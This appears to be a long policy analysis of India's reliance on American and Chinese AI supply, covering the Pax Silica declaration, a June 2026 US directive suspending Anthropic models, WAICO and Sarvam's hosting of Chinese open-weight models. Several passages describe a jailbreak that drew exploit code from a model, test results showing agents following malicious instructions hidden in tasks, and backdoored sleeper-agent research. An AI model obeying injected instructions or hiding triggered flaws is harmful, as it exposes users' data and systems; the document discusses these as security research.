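American companies can sell India nearly everything it needs for AI, and their government usually wants them to. But Washington cut off reactor fuel after 1978 and AI models in June 2026, when Indian customers were counting on both, and none of its current promises would legally stop it from doing so again. India can sensibly run ordinary services on American technology if it keeps a fallback, but American supply is a poor substitute for the ability to build models.

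### What India signed in February 2026

An executive order of July 2025 directed American agencies to speed up exports of the whole "American AI stack", from chips and servers to models and applications. ISAS (2026), an institute for South Asian studies in Singapore, thinks Washington cannot do without India's engineers, data and market. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American delegation in Delhi promoted "real AI sovereignty" and rejected global governance of AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who promotes Pax Silica, said more bluntly at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that he wanted American-led systems to be "the global default". He also complained that America's opponents use dependency "as a leash", and many Indians fear that Washington will use India's dependency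 in the same way.

On 20 February India joined Pax Silica by signing its declaration, and also signed the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership. Gulf Today (2026) reports that Krishnan, Helberg and the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, signed, and that the partnership is a "bilateral addendum" to the declaration.

Neither text contains a binding duty. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members mostly "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". For the full range of AI technology, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", but they do not define a trusted partner or set any quantity, period or penalty. The Madrid-based Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration "a non-binding declaration of intent".

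The declaration mentions overcapacity and dumping, trusted data centres and networks, and cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, but it does not name China. Washington would clearly like India to keep Chinese equipment out, but the word "respective" leaves the policy to India. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, sees the group as a way to promote American technology and contain Chinese technology. He expects India to keep hedging, and to exclude Chinese suppliers only by its own decision, as it did with the telecoms company Huawei. The declaration does not mention open-weight models, and India has not promised to avoid Chinese ones, though an American official might one day argue that they fall outside the "trusted ecosystem of AI developers" that the members support.

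India is also free to build whatever models it likes. The declaration lists "frontier foundation models" among the subjects for partnership. In the AI Opportunity Partnership, reprinted in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), the two governments intend to cooperate on access to computing power and processors and to advance innovation in AI models. They use their strongest verb, "pledge", for regulation that favours innovation. They also agree that failing to lead in AI, rather than AI's advancement, is a significant risk for the free world. If an American government later asked India not to build frontier models, it would be reversing this position.

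In June, Washington offered a similar text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, to a wider group. Its signatories "support" such regulation but do not pledge it. The statement adds the aim of expanding access to computing power and mentions both open and closed models. None of this entitles Indian buyers to chips.

### Reactor fuel, a supercomputer and a chip rule

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. India agreed to use only that fuel and to allow inspections there. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. Four years later Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which stopped nuclear exports to countries like India unless they accepted inspections at all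 their nuclear facilities, including those that had nothing to do with American fuel.

India refused, arguing that a new American law could not change an existing agreement. President Carter still wanted to send two more shipments in 1980, and the Senate allowed it by two votes. The supply then stopped. In 1982 President Reagan and Indira Gandhi agreed that France would take over the supply, so the reactors kept running. Many in Congress thought India had broken faith first with its 1974 test, which is a reasonable view. But for an Indian official deciding whether to rely on an American contract today, the main lesson is that Congress could override the executive's promise fifteen years after it was made.

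In the 1980s India wanted to buy supercomputers from the American company Cray, but American officials worried that Indian scientists would use them to design nuclear weapons or missiles. They approved one for weather forecasting, with conditions on its use, but blocked the sale of a more powerful one to the Indian Institute of Science. In 1988 the Indian government set up C-DAC, which built an Indian supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. It gained speed by dividing a calculation among many modest processors.

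PARAM showed that a small Indian team could produce a useful machine quickly, and Indians often cite it as proof that foreign restrictions make the country build its own technology. But its processors came from Inmos, a British company, and India did not go on to lead the world in supercomputing. Training a frontier model also means dividing work among many processors, as PARAM did, but today's developers need the newest chips. Very few companies can supply these, so an Indian team could not replace Nvidia's best products with ordinary parts as easily as C-DAC replaced a Cray.

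The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, was another attempt to limit the chips India could buy. It divided countries into three groups and put India in the middle one. Bhandari explains that India would have needed licences for advanced chips. The rule capped most countries in this group at roughly 50,000 of the best GPUs through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The IndiaAI Mission alone now lists 45,000 GPUs, though many are weaker models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

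India benefited from that reversal. Bhandari calls Pax Silica a "volte-face" and notes that it has no licensing requirement "yet". But in little over a year Washington had gone from rationing chip sales to India to promoting them, mostly for reasons other than India's own actions. A government planning a data centre that will need new chips for ten years cannot assume that the present policy will last.

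### The June 2026 directive

India had only just gained access to Anthropic's most powerful cybersecurity model when the directive arrived. In early June a few Indian organisations received Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. They got it through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use such models for defence. Anthropic released two newer models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

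Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards.

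Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that this was routine defensive work and that no model's safeguards are perfect. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the directive cut Indians off from a capability they could still get from a Chinese model. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and it says the government had given it only verbal evidence.

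Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. This may have helped foreign customers, because a ban that also hurts American companies is harder to keep in place. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the directive, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If they adopt such controls, a later order could exclude Indians without affecting Americans.

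Few Indian firms can have built anything important on models that had been available for three days, so their alarm was mostly about what might happen next. Neehar Pathare, who runs the security company 63SATS Cybertech, said in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* that the withdrawal created a "dangerous asymmetry of defence". Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, said that a company relying on technology controlled by outsiders had to accept that it was vulnerable. Paras Chopra, founder of the Indian research lab Lossfunk, pointed out that building a model like Fable was "a compute and funding game".

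Indian organisations could not upgrade to Mythos 5, but they probably kept Mythos Preview because the directive did not affect Anthropic's other models. It is less clear which organisations had access. Financial Express included government agencies among the recipients, but The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that CERT-In, the national agency for responding to cyber attacks, was still only a candidate for access in June.

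### How access came back

Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department while its foreign customers waited. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that officials promised to lift the restrictions once the company dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days.

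Fable 5 was more restrictive when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also wrongly flagged ordinary coding and debugging work more often, which an Indian software exporter would notice. Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model.

In return, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Washington could therefore examine the next such model before any Indian customer saw it. According to Paubox, an email-security company, Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the result but said the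 episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Foreign buyers cannot predict the next decision if the US government approves models without publishing its criteria.

Mythos 5 did not return to India when Fable 5 did. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for foreign Glasswing partners. The Financial Express article *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* described this as Washington's decision to keep restricting the model. The controls had formally ended, but India still had to wait for American approval.

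### What India's government said and did

Krishnan was in Washington on 25 June, while the directive was in force. He said India wanted to use models like Claude in health care and agriculture but needed to know that access would not suddenly end (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). That same day, 35 countries signed an AI declaration at an American event celebrating Pax Silica's growth. The directive covered even the group's members, which *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists as including India, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

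According to NDTV Profit's *India Secures Tech Access Guarantee From US Following Global Mythos AI Revocation*, Krishnan said the Americans had assured him they would not withdraw access to technology after granting it. "Guarantee" in the headline is too strong. There is no published text, and the US government gave the assurance while still withholding Fable 5, which Indians had been using two weeks earlier. A few days later, ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) quoted Krishnan as saying only that India had received "an understanding of how the US looks at this particular issue".

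The assurance also covers only access that Washington has already granted. A government that takes such a promise seriously has a reason to grant less, because it could not withdraw the access later. Helberg told India to expect a gradual release of advanced models to trusted partners, which would fit that approach. India might then have reliable access to models that are no longer the best.

By July, the information technology ministry had begun testing critical software with other models. Krishnan put their capability at 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's, without naming a benchmark. CERT-In ran the tests in a "war room" while talks with Anthropic and Washington continued, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). The ministry also encouraged departments to spend at least 15 per cent of their technology budgets on cybersecurity. This was sensible,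 because old vulnerabilities in government systems need fixing whichever model finds them.

CERT-In received Mythos later in the year but has used it only in small experiments, because it does not want to send large amounts of sensitive data to a model on somebody else's servers. The Indian Express also mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, which would make any foreign security agency careful. So even when Washington allows the supply of a model, India may not be able to use it where it would help most.

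Private access has become more routine. In November, Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, said it had obtained Mythos 5.2, the latest version. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic verifies each organisation and decides which security tasks it may perform. Data Ingenious did not say what Anthropic had allowed it to do.

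### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when one side would benefit from making a binding promise but cannot make one. Suppose the United States wants India to forgo developing frontier AI and offers lasting access to American models in return. India must give up its capability early, but the United States must keep supplying models for decades. If the Americans later find a reason to stop, India will have lost its bargaining power, and the Americans will know it. An Indian government that foresees this will refuse the deal, even though a reliable promise would make both countries better off.

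Even a sincere American president cannot guarantee India's supply. A later president can cancel an executive order, just as Trump's administration cancelled Biden's chip rule. Congress can pass a law that overrides an earlier agreement, as it did with Tarapur. A department can act by letter in an afternoon. A contract with Anthropic or Nvidia gives India little protection either, because an American company has to obey its government and normally would not owe damages for doing so.

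An Indian customer could also lose its American supplier because of the supplier's dispute with Washington, even if the dispute has nothing to do with India. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a disagreement with Anthropic over the model's use in surveillance and weapons, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*.

How reliable would American access have to be? In the previous example of a bargain, India needed the chance that access lasted to be above 0.79, or above 0.99 if it put a higher value on keeping its options. If h is the chance of a lasting cut-off in any one year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is

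(1 − h)¹⁰.

This stays above 0.79 only if h is below about 2.3 per cent, and above 0.99 only if h is below about 0.1 per cent.

We cannot tell from the historical record whether American supply meets either standard. Tarapur is the only lasting withdrawal described here in the 63 years since the 1963 agreement, which suggests a rate of about 1.6 per cent a year. But with a single event, the usual 95 per cent range for the yearly rate runs from about 0.04 per cent to nearly 9 per cent, so the chance of ten years without such a withdrawal could be anywhere from 40 per cent to more than 99 per cent. Nuclear fuel may also be a bad guide to AI, whose importance to security is changing much faster.

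### Why American supply might be steadier than it looks

The June directive was short-lived, and Washington did not aim it at India. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* points out that the directive treated a bank in Mumbai and a university in Berlin alike. The government had a specific concern, Anthropic changed its safeguards, and foreign users regained the general-purpose model within three weeks. Customers could use Anthropic's other models throughout, so a hospital would hardly have faced a crisis if it had to switch to a slightly older model for 19 days.

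This is a good argument against treating the directive as a second Tarapur, where Congress objected to India's own nuclear policy. It is less reassuring about the future, because being a trusted partner does not protect a country from an order that covers all foreigners. India could have restored its Tarapur fuel by accepting inspections, though it didn't want to. In June 2026 India could do nothing to satisfy Washington, because the concern was about an American company's safeguards.

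Even a short interruption could be dangerous in cyber defence. An attacker who knew that a bank had lost its best defensive model could attack during the outage.

The United States has a lot to lose by becoming an unreliable supplier. India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai after the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services*, and Anthropic's lab there should open in early 2027. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian software exporter, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees and building products on it for clients. American AI companies also depend heavily on foreign engineers, many of them Indian. The directive barred Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models, which must have made the company eager to end it.

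Those interests probably shortened the shutdown, but they did not prevent it. The officials who signed the directive were responsible for national security, and the company bore most of the commercial cost. Customers reacted by looking elsewhere. Financial Express reports that Indian firms have been considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Fear of losing customers to China may restrain Washington more than any promise to India, as long as Chinese models are good enough to be a real alternative.

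American companies will probably keep selling India chips and ordinary models in most years. Supply is least certain for the newest models and those most useful in cyber attack and defence. Those are also the models India would find hardest to replace if it had given up building its own.

### Stockpiles

India's experience at Tarapur influenced the nuclear deal of 2005–2008, in which India obtained American support for a reserve of reactor fuel. A reserve of chips would work less well because chips, unlike uranium, become outdated in storage. If the performance of new chips doubled every two years (an illustrative rate), a chip stored for six years would do an eighth as much work as a new one.

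A stockpile of spare chips would still protect existing services, and India has built one unintentionally. If only a fifth of the Mission's 45,000 GPUs are in use, about 36,000 are available as spares. If 5 per cent of the 9,000 working chips failed each year, India would need 450 replacements. Its present services could therefore outlast almost any embargo, provided the idle chips are of suitable types. The stockpile would do little for a frontier programme, which has to keep buying the newest chips.

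Buyers cannot stockpile access to a closed model, because the supplier runs it each time they ask a question. An Indian agency could use a model to find as many software flaws as possible before a cut-off, and the repairs would last. But it would have no help with flaws in software written after the cut-off.

### Weights held in India

Krishnan said in July that advanced models "should be accessible within our borders", according to NDTV Profit's *Looking At Sandbox AI Model With 60-70% of Mythos Capabilities*. If he meant that the models should run on servers in India, Anthropic already serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres there. Local hosting would have made no difference in June, because the directive depended on a person's nationality and not on where the servers were.

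India would be much safer if it held the weights of a closed model on machines its own engineers controlled. An American order could stop updates and technical help, but the model would keep working. The supplier would have to trust India to prevent theft and misuse, and Washington would probably have to approve the export. Both would be more willing to hand over an older model, because its secrets would be worth less.

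American open-weight models give India the same protection without special permission. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment report records a strong view that export controls should not apply to these models, and a suggestion that the two governments support open models in a joint statement. This is one of the easiest assurances for Washington to offer. It is also one of the most credible for models already released, because nobody can recall copies that Indians have downloaded. It would not oblige American companies to publish their next models.

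### Several suppliers

A customer whose software could switch between American suppliers would have lost little in June. The directive covered two models from one company, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that worried the government.

The benefit of having several American suppliers depends on whether they fail at different times. Suppose each of three suppliers is unavailable 5 per cent of the time. If their interruptions are independent, as with a technical fault at Anthropic, all three will be unavailable together for about an hour a year. But if the interruptions always result from an order that applies to all American companies, such as a general US export rule, the customer loses access to all three for about 18 days a year, the same as with one supplier.

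India replaced American fuel for the Tarapur nuclear plant with fuel from France, and later from China and Russia. Many states could enrich uranium to the level Tarapur needed, but China is the only country outside Washington's control with frontier AI suppliers comparable to America's.

### A treaty

A legally binding agreement could give India clearer rights than Pax Silica does. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Financial Express that India should ask for the same treatment as American allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, wanted eligibility to be based on published tiers, because case-by-case approvals could turn access into a bargaining tool. Such a framework would have helped in July, when India was waiting for Mythos 5 without knowing what it had to do to get access,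 but not on 12 June, when even America's closest allies lost access.

A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so it would carry more weight than a promise from one president. But Congress could override it in American law with a later statute, and a president could withdraw from it, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was the reason it gave in June.

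The most useful clause might therefore be a notice period. If Washington had to give twelve months' warning before ending access, a hospital could change suppliers and an Indian developer could adapt an open model. American officials might agree to this for models that had been on sale for some time, but would be unlikely to do so for a model they thought people were currently using to commit cyber attacks.

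India could also make any promise to limit its training of models conditional on American supply, so that the limit would lapse automatically if access stopped for more than, say, thirty days. This would be fairer than an unconditional renunciation, and it would give Washington a reason to maintain access. But India would recover only the legal right to build. If its best engineers had left and its chips were old, an Indian frontier model would still be years away. To make the clause a real threat, India would have to keep a team that could train large models throughout the agreement, and the United States would have to accept that India was staying ready to leave.

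## Does China have an offer India would take?

India already uses the most valuable thing China offers, open-weight models, and needs no agreement to do it. It has stayed out of WAICO, the AI organisation that China founded in July 2026, and has not taken up President Xi Jinping's proposal, made in Delhi in September, for an open-source AI community. China is not publicly known to have asked India to limit Indian models in return for any of the three. But free Chinese models affect any later bargain, because with them India would be hurt less by losing American ones.

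### Membership of WAICO

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation for cooperation on AI and its global governance. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Seven of the 37 members (Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa) also belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are in BRICS but not in WAICO.

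A council takes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the council can admit others as observers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by a project representing European standards bodies in China, lists three priorities: training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and support for the United Nations. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards. None of these aims would limit which AI models India could train.

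The standards work probably matters most to India, whose software companies sell worldwide and would rather help write a standard than adapt to one. The other benefits look small. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech the day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. If India received a fifth of them, roughly its share of the developing world's population, 200 Indians a year would attend. Xi also promised centres for AI applications with BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, among other groups. India belongs to both, so it could use those centres without joining WAICO.

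The cost of WAICO membership is unclear. Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA* reported in July that the founders had not yet specified a budget or how members would share it. It warned that joining did not guarantee Cameroon any money, computing power or technology. India would have even less reason to count on them, since it is richer and a rival of China.

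### Xi's proposals to BRICS

Xi came to New Delhi for the BRICS summit in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th he invited the other members to join WAICO, and on Sunday he proposed five joint projects. One was an open-source AI community, led by China, that would help members develop and use large language models and run training courses. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists the other four: a partnership of special economic zones, a shared cloud platform, help with smart factories, and an alliance of engineers whose countries would recognise one another's professional standards.

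The AI community could be valuable if Chinese engineers taught Indian teams to manage very large training runs, but seminars would not teach them that. The cloud platform could be worse for India than the models it can already download, because whoever ran the servers could see India's data or cut off its access. India would need to know where the servers were and who controlled them.

The summit's joint declaration mentions neither the community nor the cloud platform, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. The leaders instead called for cooperation on access to AI resources "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", as quoted in Stan's *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) takes the omission as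 a sign that India and the Emirates, among others, have not fully embraced China's vision. That may be right, but the omission is weak evidence of a rejection because the leaders issued the declaration on Saturday and Xi presented the community on Sunday. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and can propose the plan again.

### Why India has stayed out of WAICO

India's reasons probably have more to do with China than with AI. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) offers security concerns and India's other alignments only as a possible explanation for the decision, but much in the two countries' recent history supports it.

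On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, on the disputed border in Ladakh. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. These were the first deaths in fighting on that border for 45 years. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat, as threats to its sovereignty and security, and it later banned hundreds more. The government banned TikTok even though perhaps 200 million Indians, many of them voters, used it. It had also begun to require official approval for investment from neighbouring countries, and in 2021 it left Huawei out of its 5G trials.

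China also supplies most of the weapons that Pakistan imports. After India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, deputy chief of the Indian army, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments. Pakistan then signed the WAICO agreement as a founding member. Pakistan's presence alone would not keep India out, since both countries already belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. But India seems unlikely to rely on Chinese AI experts for anything useful to its army.

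Ashok Kantha, a former Indian ambassador to China, thinks India is unlikely to join WAICO. In the Indian Express article *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*, he calls it a unilateral initiative to advance a "China-centric agenda" and compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. India has always objected to Belt and Road, partly because one of its routes crosses territory in Kashmir that India claims. SESEC, by contrast, leaves open whether WAICO's members will have real influence or end up adopting Chinese standards.

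In his Shanghai speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a position that would be awkward for India. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reads this as a complaint mainly about American semiconductor controls. But India also banned TikTok on national security grounds, and Beijing could use the same principle against India's restrictions on Chinese technology.

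India has joined a Chinese initiative before. It helped found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Beijing-based bank that China proposed, and became its second-largest shareholder and one of its biggest borrowers. The bank offered India large loans and a substantial vote. India joined before Galwan and might hesitate more today, but it would probably consider WAICO more seriously if China offered a similar say in decisions and some computing power.

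The Week warns that India risks isolation as other BRICS countries join WAICO and China shapes the rules. This risk seems modest for now, because WAICO was still choosing its leaders in August, India can work on standards through older international bodies, and any state may join later. Waiting would be riskier if members began to buy only AI systems that met WAICO's standards.

### The thaw since October 2024

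On 21 October 2024 India announced an agreement with China on patrols in Depsang and Demchok, the last two places where their troops had been blocking each other since 2020. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, met Xi in Russia two days later. In 2025 Indian pilgrims returned to Mount Kailash in Tibet, direct flights resumed, and Modi went to China for the first time in seven years. Relations continued to improve with Xi's visit to Delhi in 2026.

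But the border remains unsettled, and both armies still had tens of thousands of soldiers near it in late 2025. In August 2025, when some Indians found they could open TikTok's website, officials said the ban still applied. China also tightened its licensing of rare-earth magnet exports that year, which left Indian carmakers short of parts and gave India a recent reason to be wary of depending on Chinese supplies.

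The thaw makes it easier for Indian companies to deal with Chinese ones, but it has not gone far enough for India to rely on Beijing for something it could not replace, such as a hosted AI service. Open weights are much easier to accept because an Indian company keeps its copy even if relations get worse.

### Sarvam and the Chinese models

The Indian government treated Chinese models differently from Chinese apps well before the recent dispute. In January 2025 Vaishnaw said that India could host DeepSeek's models on its own servers to protect users' data. An Indian company can run these models on a machine with no connection to China, whereas TikTok's owner ran the app itself and could collect data from every phone that had it installed.

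On 16 November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets customers send questions to AI models on its computers in India and pay per token. Customers can choose Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma or one of four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and recent versions of Qwen, GLM and Kimi), according to Barik's *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models*.

Sarvam said the DeepSeek model was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day. ANI's *Sarvam AI Co-founder Clarifies Use of Chinese Models Amid Controversy* adds that 95.7 per cent of the prompt tokens came from a cache, which stores text the system has already processed, such as long instructions that a customer sends with every question. The new text was therefore at most about 19 billion tokens a day, close to the 20 billion that the imagined rural health service would need. This is a large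 business for an Indian AI company, but much smaller than it would be if all 450 billion tokens were new.

Critics objected that Sarvam, which had public money to build an Indian alternative, was selling Chinese models. The government disclosed support for Sarvam worth ₹246.72 crore, including computing power. Nischal Jain, co-founder of Egma AI, said people had hoped Sarvam would be India's answer to the United States and China and found the news "demotivating", though he sympathised with both sides.

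Sarvam's founders answered the complaint about money. Pratyush Kumar said the government had paid the subsidy to companies that rent out GPUs, and that Sarvam had used the discounted time to train its own model. Token Factory runs on separate chips that private investors paid for, according to Rai in *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform*. This separation is less complete than it sounds, because a discount on training frees investors' money for other things. But Kumar argued that selling tokens helps pay for building models, and a bankrupt developer couldn't help the Mission.

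On 25 November, Krishnan defended Sarvam, saying that hosting open-weight models in India neither broke the Mission's principles nor misused its incentives. He said the state would keep supporting Sarvam's work on a trillion-parameter model, and added that the government was using "some of these services" internally (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). It is unclear whether he meant Chinese models or only Indian ones on similar platforms.

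Krishnan's defence is sound if India mainly wants services that no foreign government can switch off. It is less convincing if India wants people who can train frontier models, because operating somebody else's model teaches only part of that skill. The revenue helps only if Sarvam spends it on training. An engineer at Jarvislabs, a rival Indian host, claimed that his company ran three of the same models at least as fast and for less money, so Sarvam may not earn much profit from them. This competition helps Indian customers, who can move the same model to another Indian host if one fails.

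### Kantha's rule and the security of Chinese models

Kantha would keep Chinese models out of government systems, critical infrastructure and sensitive data. He thinks it would be hard to stop private companies using them for low-risk commercial applications, so he asks only that they test the models for security and run them in India. Under his proposal, a shop could use DeepSeek to answer customers' questions, but a tax office or an electricity grid operator could not use it. If Krishnan's remark referred to Chinese models, the government is already using them where Kantha says it should not.

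Hosting a model in India stops its developer from reading users' questions, as long as the surrounding software sends nothing out, but it does not change how the model behaves. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, reported that agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. If a hospital let such a model read incoming email, a stranger's message might make the model disclose patients' records.

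DeepSeek's model may also write less secure code for India's border forces. In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time when prompts contained no politically sensitive words. When the researchers told it that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. An Indian agency working along the Tibetan border would find it hard to avoid mentioning Tibet in its prompts.

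Both testers were American, and one was a government body with an interest in promoting American AI. Chinese companies have released many newer models since, and the results do not show that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the same faults. They are still a reason for an Indian company to test each version in the way it intends to use it, and they support limiting what a model can do without a person's approval.

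Testing may miss a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular signal, because a tester who doesn't know the signal might never trigger it. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated such backdoors in 2024 with models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. There is no public proof that a Chinese developer has released a model with a backdoor of this kind. The risk is still a good reason to exclude Chinese models from a power grid, where one failure could do enormous harm, but a much weaker reason to exclude them from a shop.

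The rule still leaves a gap in cyber defence, where India most needs powerful models. India would have to use American models, which Washington can withdraw, or Indian ones, which are weaker. American open-weight models such as Gemma would help, and India would have less reason to fear that their makers were working for Beijing, but the models would need the same tests.

Kantha also proposes that India build more computing power, chips and models at home, and develop the ability to test frontier systems independently. He wants India to seek a role in arrangements for reporting AI incidents, to press nuclear powers to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and to insist that BRICS AI projects be based on consensus and favour no country's technology. He admits that it will be hard to develop an alternative to what China is offering BRICS. Independent testing is the cheapest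 of these proposals to start, and India needs it whichever country's models it uses.

### How open weights affect a bargain

Tran's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by five to twelve months is a reasonable guide, but the gap in real work may be larger because companies can train their models to do well on published tests. On some tasks the gap may be very small, if Anthropic is right about Kimi K2.7 and the demonstration behind the June directive. If they lost American models, most companies could carry on with something like last year's technology, though this would be annoying and sometimes expensive.

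The earlier formula for a bargain assumed that India would have nothing of value if American access failed. Let F be the value of the open-weight models it could use instead. The improvement in access under a deal then becomes

[p₁A₁ + (1 − p₁)F] − [p₀A₀ + (1 − p₀)F],

where, as before, A₁ and A₀ are the values of access with and without a deal, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances that this access lasts. With the same invented numbers (A₁ = 100, p₁ = 0.9, A₀ = 80, and 15 for security and money together), India's total gain from a deal is as follows.

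| Value of open models (F) | India's present access is fairly reliable (p₀ = 0.8) | India's present access is unreliable (p₀ = 0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 41 | 65 |
| 30 | 38 | 53 |
| 60 | 35 | 41 |

Open models make only a small difference in the middle column but a large one in the right column. If the American government made India's present access unreliable, the value of a deal would rise by 24 without open models, but by only 6 if F is 60. If India valued its option to build at 50, it would give in when F was 0 or 30 and refuse when F was 60. Good Chinese models therefore remove most of the force of an American threat to cut India off from models, without any help from the Chinese government.

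Chinese open models do much less to protect India from an American threat over chips. Sarvam runs its Chinese models on Nvidia hardware. According to Kantha, Washington expects trusted partners to keep China out of their AI systems, and it could make future chip sales conditional on not hosting Chinese models. If India followed Kantha's rule, F in government and critical infrastructure would have to come from Indian or American open models, so an American threat would still work best there.

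F also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. They have good commercial reasons to, since many foreign customers who would never send data to a server in China will run a Chinese model locally. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 150,000 adapted versions. But Alibaba has kept some of its most capable models closed, and Stan reports that Beijing is considering curbs on Chinese models. Xi's promises to BRICS would make a sudden stop embarrassing, though he has not committed to publishing any particular model.

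If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the gap would grow by a month each month unless developers elsewhere filled it. After two years, India's best open models would be 29 to 36 months behind the closed ones, not counting any improvements by Indian engineers. In the example, F might fall from 60 to 30. An India with unreliable American access and an option worth 50 would then accept the deal it had refused, so Beijing's decision would give Washington more bargaining power.

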